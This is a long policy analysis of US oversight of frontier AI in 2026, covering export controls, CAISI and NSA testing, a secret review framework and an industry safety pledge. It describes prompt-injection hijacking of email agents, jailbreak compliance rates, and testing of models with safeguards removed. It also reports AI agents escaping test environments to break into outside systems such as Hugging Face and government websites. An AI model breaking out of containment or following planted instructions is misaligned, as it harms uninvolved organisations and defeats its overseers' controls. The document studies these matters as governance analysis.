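A rule that companies must get approval before releasing a model would need a statute, and the June 2 order invokes none, as Just Security points out. The GPT-5.6 request had no statutory force, but officials did not need it as long as OpenAI was willing to agree.

The government had some statutory basis for acting against Anthropic. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the executive branch broad power over exports so that it could control foreign access to sensitive technology. The legal question is whether Commerce exceeded that power.

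Recent Supreme Court decisions would help a developer argue that the export law does not let the government decide when Americans may use a major new technology. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The developer could say that Congress wrote the export law to control what foreigners get, and that a power this important should not be read into it by implication.

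The government would answer that its order to Anthropic restricted only foreigners, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. It probably has the better argument when a control is short and aimed at a specific danger. Its argument would be weaker if Commerce routinely imposed controls on new models and lifted them when a company met conditions that had little to do with foreign access. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

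The First Amendment raises a separate problem. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether they would see a restriction on releasing a model as a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

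In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision never became binding. The comparison helps AI developers but is far from conclusive, because nobody can read billions of model weights the way programmers read and discuss source code.

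In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system for speech must have a short deadline, quick access to a judge, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. The conditions in Lutnick's letter would probably fail that standard because they set no criteria or procedure for reimposing the controls. But a court would apply it only if it first decided that Anthropic's models, or their answers, were protected speech.

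It is hard to get a court to review an export control. The 2018 export act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions for judicial review. A developer can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but the controls may end before a court rules. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, when a lawsuit would barely have started, and courts often dismiss a case once the disputed action has ended. Anthropic could have argued that the dispute continued because Commerce was threatening to reimpose the controls.

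A request is harder still to challenge, since the company has formally agreed to it. In a similar situation, the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats to make them suppress speech for the government. Judges look at what the official said, whether the official has power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether anyone mentioned consequences.

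The result of this test is mixed for GPT-5.6, even if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech. The two offices that approached OpenAI don't issue export controls, and OpenAI has described a request, not a threat. But another part of the same administration had shut down the models of a rival, Anthropic, 13 days before the request became public. The Center for American Progress calls that action an "implicit threat" to every developer that followed. OpenAI's leaders may plausibly have seen their choice that way, but only they know how much it affected them. They also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, including some uncertainty about what the model could do.

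### The government's best defence

The administration's strongest argument is that it acted briefly, on particular models, for reasons most of its critics accept. A licensing system imposes a general duty to get permission. In June, officials intervened over two unusually capable releases, and the restrictions ended after 18 days in one case and 13 in the other. Both cases are consistent with the White House science office's earlier statement that it did not want to oversee every new model.

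In the Fable case, officials had learned of a way round the safeguards of a model already on sale. Waiting for Congress would have made no sense, and a request might have taken too long. They used a power Congress had given them to restrict the model, and lifted the restriction once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It mainly objects to the lack of rules and to the people currently using the power.

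A defender of voluntary review can say that OpenAI sensibly chose to spend 13 more days on security for GPT-5.6. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, made the broader case for cooperation between the companies and the government in December, calling it "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

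This defence works better for two isolated cases than for a regular practice. In December, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He likened this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the government's handling of the encryption problem. He did not name the models or explain what a rejection involved, so a rejection could be anything from a warning that a company chose to heed to an outright ban. If the report is right, however, there were more cases than the two that are public.

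Secrecy also weakens the claim that companies are simply cooperating. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But outsiders would have difficulty finding out if one did, and a company that depends on the next approval has little reason to tell them.

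### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's reported request about cryptography is a useful test of informal pressure because the companies seem to have agreed to only part of it. The request concerned their internal research, not a product launch.

VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. The talks had been going on since the summer, though VandeHei does not date the request. A New York Times report, as summarised by Digg, adds that the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small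 team coordinating with the agency.

On 2 December, the NSA urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and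 when.

The companies did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Companies that had fully accepted a pause seem unlikely to have made this statement. However, VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused, and one could have paused for a while.

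The White House shared the statement on social media without criticising it, along with Clayton's, in which he also reminded the companies of their commitment to act responsibly. Then, on 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports, as Barrett (2026) describes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The denial and VandeHei's account may conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can deny that it is slowing AI in general and still have asked for a pause in one narrow field.

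This suggests that an informal request can get companies to keep secrets and tighten their security, which they had good reasons to do anyway, but may not get them to stop valuable research. This is the closest case so far to a refusal without a penalty, but it is weak evidence that companies can refuse without one, because these companies never openly refused and could still be penalised. They also acted together. A developer that disagreed with the government alone, with a finished model waiting to go on sale, would be much more exposed.

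### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would come from a developer that declined the 30-day review, or declined to limit a launch, and released a covered frontier model on its own schedule. If Commerce then took no action against the developer, "voluntary" would be a fair description. However, a refusal by a developer on good terms with the White House would be weak evidence of how officials would treat Anthropic. If Commerce responded with export controls, it would need to show that it was reacting to a danger in the model and not to the refusal.

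A court ruling could settle what the government is allowed to do, though not what it does in private. The most useful ruling would decide whether access to a hosted model counts as an export, because the government's power to shut down a closed model on short notice depends largely on that. Developers have little incentive to sue while restrictions last only two or three weeks and they need the same officials' goodwill for their next release. A lawsuit would be more likely over a restriction lasting several months, or from a business customer with less to lose.

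The administration could also answer much of the criticism itself by publishing a rule. Commerce could specify which safeguard failures lead to controls, how a developer can contest the controls and what it must do to have them lifted. The White House could publish the voluntary framework, or at least the parts that don't reveal how the classified tests work. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, asked in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

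Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced on 2 September that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has gone to court to enforce its own request. If the group wins, the first thing to look for in the framework's text is what happens to a company that declines review.

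## Whether federal testers are capable, independent and open to scrutiny

A compulsory review of frontier models would rely on much the same testers as the voluntary one. CAISI has done most of the publicly known federal testing. It has a budget of $10 million a year and has had no permanent director since July 2026. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are covered frontier models.

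### CAISI's changes of name and mission

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden's Executive Order 14110. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners, and had asked those partners to work on reducing ideological bias. On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

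The announcement kept the testing programme, including the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests of whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also directed CAISI to compare American models with those of rival countries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift from safety towards standards and innovation. It was also a shift towards security, since the hacking and weapons tests stayed while the work on fairness was dropped.

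CAISI is supposed to find dangers in American companies' models, but it is also instructed to defend those companies' interests against foreign rules. These duties can conflict, because a damaging report on an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to act.

The current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Money and directors

An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't want weak oversight, though a larger CAISI could also test models faster and shorten the wait for releases.

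CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and removed him within days. According to 张雅琦 (2026) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Washington Post's sources said officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. Apart from that dispute, his appointment raised a legitimate concern, because he would have been testing the models of his former employer and its rivals. But most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies.

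His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. Neither he nor the Commerce Department gave a reason, so the resignation is poor evidence of pressure on the testers. Quartz (2026) reports that the department promised to announce a new director in the coming weeks and made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting head. Raman had joined NIST only on 3 June, and in November he was still doing both jobs.

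CAISI had no permanent director during the months when the White House was finishing the framework and putting it into use. An acting head can keep tests running, but has a harder time arguing with a cabinet secretary over an unwelcome result or winning a larger budget.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, notes that the earlier partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed in August 2024. CAISI did not publish the new terms, so outsiders can't compare them with the old ones.

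The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Within a month, the June 2 order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the new review.

By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since August 2024, roughly as fast as American developers were releasing frontier models in spring 2026. A small office can therefore do a lot of testing, but the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were. An evaluation can be anything from a few days of standard questions to weeks of expert attacks, and CAISI has published reports on only a few of its evaluations.

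### How an evaluation works

The developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before its release and often in a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want that version because a model can refuse a task it is able to do. If an ordinary public model declines a tester's request to break into a water company's control system, the tester learns that the safeguard held against that request, but not whether the model could have broken in.

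Testers can measure the model's abilities with its safeguards off, then attack the normal version to see how much effort it takes to bypass them. The two results should be considered together because weak safeguards matter far more on a model with advanced hacking skills, as they apparently did with Fable 5.

Hacking is fairly easy to score, because testers can see whether the program breaks. Weapons are harder, because testers won't build a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so specialists have to judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. In some fields, such as nuclear weapons, the correct answers are secret, and a tester can't put them on an ordinary server to mark a model's work. The May agreements therefore allow tests in classified settings.

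Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on national security risks that the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements". The tests mattered more in practice for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was waiting for the government's verdict before a general release.

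A short evaluation by a small team is better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a network during a test clearly can do so, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

### The reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The most detailed public example of CAISI's work is its report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). The Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 sets of tests, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the report is mainly useful as a sample of CAISI's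 methods.

| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 tests |
| Resistance to a common trick for bypassing safeguards | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
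| Resistance to hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The hijacking test concerns a danger to a model's own user. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read and act on its email. An attacker can send a message containing hidden instructions, and a badly protected agent will follow them instead of the company's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

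The safeguard and hijacking results are the strongest part of the report, because small changes in method couldn't explain such large differences. But they describe the models as CAISI ran them. A developer can add filters to a model in its own service, and anyone running an open-weight model can add or remove protections, so the 94% figure doesn't necessarily apply to every product built on DeepSeek.

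The cost result depends on prices that companies change often and on which American model CAISI chose for the comparison. The political test covered one government's misleading claims, which makes sense for a study of Chinese influence but can't show which country's models are more politically neutral overall. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that CAISI kept private.

Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and its security findings give him some support. But the Commerce Department also promotes American exports, and its testing office had ranked American products first. This is a reason to want the method made public, as most of it was, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

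The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, run with Britain's AI Security Institute, are in some ways better evidence. Two governments took part, and the tests compared only ability. The testers also disclosed in their published account how easy the simulated network was to attack, so readers could give the result less weight.

Both reports are about Chinese models. American developers give CAISI confidential access, while Kimi K3 was already on sale and anyone could download DeepSeek's models. Under these conditions, a testing office will tend to publish more about the weaknesses of foreign models than those of domestic models, even if nobody intends it.

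CAISI has since stopped even this limited publishing. The Associated Press found that Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, and CAISI had not resumed releasing them by November.

### How CAISI and the NSA divide the work

Under the June 2 order, CAISI's tests and the NSA's classified benchmark exist side by side.

| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets models | Agreements with developers | The voluntary framework |
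| Risks covered | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, weak safeguards | Hacking |
| Formal decision | None | Whether a model is a covered frontier model |
| What the public can see | Some reports, until summer 2026 | Neither the tests nor the threshold |

The split makes sense because the NSA and CAISI would each probably do worse alone. The NSA knows which flaws hostile states are exploiting, and it employs people to break into well-defended networks. CAISI has broader experience of testing AI models, including for dangers that the benchmark leaves out.

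CAISI's influence is uncertain. 张雅琦 writes that it had no central role in the June action against Anthropic, and cites CNBC's observation that the agencies named in GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, included CAISI's parent department but not CAISI itself. But CAISI ran the tests on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic action, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as having a role in the pre-release framework.

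The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider has the access needed to find flaws in the benchmark, so a badly designed hacking test might pass a dangerous model or delay a harmless one without anyone independent catching the error.

Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes having models assessed by federally funded research centres such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are private or university-run bodies that do research mainly for the government. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government officials would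 still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

This would add time to a review that companies already want to keep short, although Liu thinks the delay is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. A bigger weakness is that the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from Anthropic or OpenAI, but would find it harder to tell their own sponsor that its benchmark is bad. An assessor who answers to Congress would help with that.

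### Moving the testers closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary of the story, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where AI decisions were being made.

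That explanation is plausible because Commerce and the intelligence agencies had fought since the spring over who should test models, and several offices shared responsibility for the framework. The arrangement was also less sudden than it looked. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, before the May agreements and the June 2 order.

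In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

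CAISI has never had the legal independence of an agency like the Federal Reserve, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its head works under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The limited protection it had came from custom, NIST's reputation for careful measurement, and some separation between the people who run tests and those who use the results to make policy.

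The move removes much of that distance. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. If their staff now supervise the testers, officials who want a model held back or released can also influence the evidence for that decision. An administration might press for a clean result for a favoured company before a big launch, or a worrying one for a company it was fighting.

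The evidence so far shows who reports to whom, not that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal arrangement is harder to monitor than a formal one, because there may be no record of who asked for what. When CAISI published its methods and results, an outside specialist had some chance of noticing a conclusion that didn't follow from the tests. Those reports have stopped, which makes the move to the White House more worrying.

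### The attempt to obtain the framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Its tests and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies.

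On 1 September, the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments in federal court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, to get the records quickly. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework a week after the suit.

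The science office gave a quick first response, handing over 132 pages by 15 September, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had been involved in the discussions.

The two sides then narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all the defendants. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

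Agencies that withhold records during a lawsuit have to list them and give reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises one such list.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
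| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The first message on this list dates from 25 June, the day that news of the GPT-5.6 request broke and more than a month before the framework was finished. The government describes the partners in the messages as cleared for access and says it derived their names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This supports the account that officials approved OpenAI's early customers rather than just receiving their names. It also suggests that they kept approving partners into September.

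The record the government cites on legal authority is a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one, with discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. Protect Democracy says the framework has no legal authority. That objection is much stronger if officials decide which customers may have a product than if they only invite companies to cooperate. No record on the list is described as GOLD EAGLE's terms.

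Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework look weaker than others. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August, though officials may have classified it since or that description may have been wrong. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the exemption for internal communications generally doesn't protect a final policy that an agency is applying. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

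### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers aim for a score just under the threshold. The tasks would also soon end up in training data, and a model could then score well because it had seen the answers.

There are also reasons to keep some trusted partners' names secret. A regional bank known to have early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target for thieves and spies. Developers don't like rivals to see their customer lists, so they might share less with the government if they expected it to publish the names.

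None of this clearly covers the whole framework. Rules on how long a review lasts, who may use the model in the meantime or how a company can dispute a decision are of little use to an attacker. If a few sentences in the seven pages reveal how the NSA measures hacking ability, officials could black them out and release the rest. The government says it can't separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe because people at the August meeting had already described the document's main outlines to reporters.

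Secrecy also gives a commercial advantage to companies that know the rules, because they can plan their testing and launches around them while competitors have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. The exemption for open-weight models reduces this disadvantage for now, but if officials extend the framework to those models, their developers will have to follow rules that their competitors helped to write.

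Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and also for avoidable mistakes. The point about mistakes may be more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. AI testing is a young field, and specialists often find that a test measured something other than what its designers intended, but they can only find this if they can examine the test.

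### Disclosures that would let outsiders judge the testing

The government could disclose a good deal without publishing any test questions, starting with the framework's procedural rules. Liu proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, also publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. An electricity company could then see whether it qualifies, and reporters could ask why a company that plainly doesn't qualify received a model.

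It would also help to publish how many models the government has reviewed, how long each review took, how many models it classed as covered, and how often developers delayed a release or changed a model afterwards. These figures would show whether reviews stay within the 30-day limit and whether the tests affect what developers release or when. If officials reviewed 20 models and no developer changed one, either the models were safe, the tests were weak, or companies were ignoring the results.

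For individual models, CAISI could return to publishing reports once a model is on sale and the developer has fixed any serious flaw. A useful report would cover:

- the risks that testers examined and those they skipped
- how long they had the model, and whether it was the final version
- which safeguards were on, and what tools the model could use
- how many attempts it got at each task, and how human experts did on the same tasks
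- what the developer changed as a result

The American and British report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave much of this in 2024 and did no obvious harm.

Judging whether CAISI is independent requires a different kind of disclosure. CAISI's reports could name the official who approved the findings, and the White House could publish the arrangement under which CAISI's staff report to it. If testers had to send their results to the developer and to Congress's oversight committees at the same time as to the White House, it would be much harder for anyone to change a finding unnoticed.

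The public still could not see the classified benchmark, so someone with a security clearance and outside the NSA's chain of command would have to check whether it predicts real hacking ability and whether the director applies the threshold equally to every company. Congress's intelligence committees could do this with technical help, or they could ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Either could tell the public whether the benchmark works without describing its contents.

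## Whether companies can police themselves

Federal testers mostly examine a model shortly before its release, but several of the worst failures of 2026 happened earlier, while developers were still testing models in-house. The White House responded with a pledge called the Joint Commitment, which six companies signed on 29 September. They promised to control their own models, hire outside auditors and have their directors supervise the work.

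### Escapes from test environments

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Developers test them in closed environments so that mistakes harm nobody. In 2026, agents from several developers got out of these environments and entered other organisations' systems. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI revealed in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without permission, as well as an incident disclosed by Meta. OpenAI also apologised after its agents got into Australian government websites, including one for Medicare statistics, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

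The known damage was small, but the incidents weakened a central argument for government restraint. In 2025 Sacks could say that the predicted harms had not appeared. A year later, AI agents were breaking into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. The developers responsible were among the richest in the industry, and some of their leaders were asking for a slowdown.

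Trump still opposed new legislation, and in late September he told the United Nations that his administration would resist global efforts to control AI. A pledge let him respond without a law or a treaty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the pledge made self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

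### What the six companies promised

The pledge's full title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Trump signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which has four commitments:

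1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **Independent audit.** An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
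4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company tests an agent that should have no internet access. Under the first commitment, it blocks the connection and installs an alarm that sounds if the agent tries to get out. The internal team then stages an escape to test the alarm. The outside auditor repeats the test and perhaps finds that the alarm misses one route. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks the managers for proof that they have fixed it. Banks organise their risk management similarly.

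The first commitment covers training, so it applies even to models the developer does not plan to release. On paper, the pledge covers more of a model's life cycle, and more kinds of danger, than the review under the June 2 order.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign this pledge, although both had signed those of 2023. Both develop models and rent out the computing power on which other companies' models run. But a company that stays out of a voluntary pledge may still want strict rules. Two weeks after the signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory incident reports, emergency shutdown systems and government-led evaluation before release, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*.

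When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the document was almost like a constitution. Courts can usually enforce a constitution, however, whereas this agreement is voluntary.

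### Penalties, publication and the choice of auditor

A company that ignores the Joint Commitment faces no penalty under it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Existing law might still apply in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised an audit it had never ordered. But under the Action Plan, the FTC is supposed to avoid burdening AI developers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI, but not the FTC.

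The companies also didn't promise to publish anything. They wrote that the four layers of checks would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors report to the board. If an auditor found that a company's alarms had failed for six months, the board would know but the public might not. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company could publish a summary after fixing the fault.

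The third gap is that the text calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence, listing qualifications or specifying what access the auditor must get. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but told Al Jazeera that it lacks independence because the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor.

Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and investors mostly trust the results because American law regulates the relationship. An audit firm may not sell certain consulting services to a public company whose accounts it checks, independent directors must choose the firm, and a separate oversight board inspects its work. Congress wrote these rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had been earning about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. AI evaluators have no comparable rules,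 so an evaluator could check a developer's controls while depending on that developer for most of its income or for early access to models.

A company can also pay for scrutiny without controlling it. Meta uses a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on social media posts and publishes its rulings. Two days after the signing, the board told AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), that independent oversight is necessary but must be well designed. The board has an obvious interest in saying so, but its funding is a useful model for AI audits.

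A less visible weakness is that the second and third commitments both call for checking whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a developer with lax controls that work as designed could pass the audit. The text also doesn't specify any result that would oblige a company to stop training a model or delay its release.

### Comparison with the 2023 pledges

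Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. Compared with those commitments, the newer pledge is stronger on verification inside the company but lets outsiders see less.

The 2023 pledges were more specific about which dangers companies should look for. They also committed companies to publishing reports, so outsiders could check whether a report had appeared and which tests it covered. But nobody had the job of checking whether a company's internal safety measures worked as it claimed.

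The Joint Commitment is more specific about who must do the checking, inside and outside the company, and whom they report to. It also explicitly covers models that break into other people's systems, the failure that caused the trouble in 2026. An auditor with good access could learn much more about a developer than a reader of its public reports could, but the public would have to take the audit's existence and result on trust.

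Neither pledge had penalties. In 2026 the companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they set no date or condition for doing so.

### The case for self-regulation

The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) argued of the first pledges that governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. The record since then gives this argument some support. The companies signed the Joint Commitment ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on mandatory testing, introduced in September 2025, was still not law more than a year later. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House lunch before the signing, said that technological progress had made obsolete the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

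However, agreeing on dates for the first steps took another 65 days, longer than signing had, and the companies have still not set a date for finishing an audit.

The second argument is about expertise. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. Developers do know their own systems best, and they have far more money than CAISI. If each of the six paid for a thorough audit, outside experts would probably examine more internal controls than the government could on its own. But the models' complexity does not show that outsiders can't assess them. CAISI's staff already evaluate frontier models, and the pledge Trump signed depends on outsiders being able to do so.

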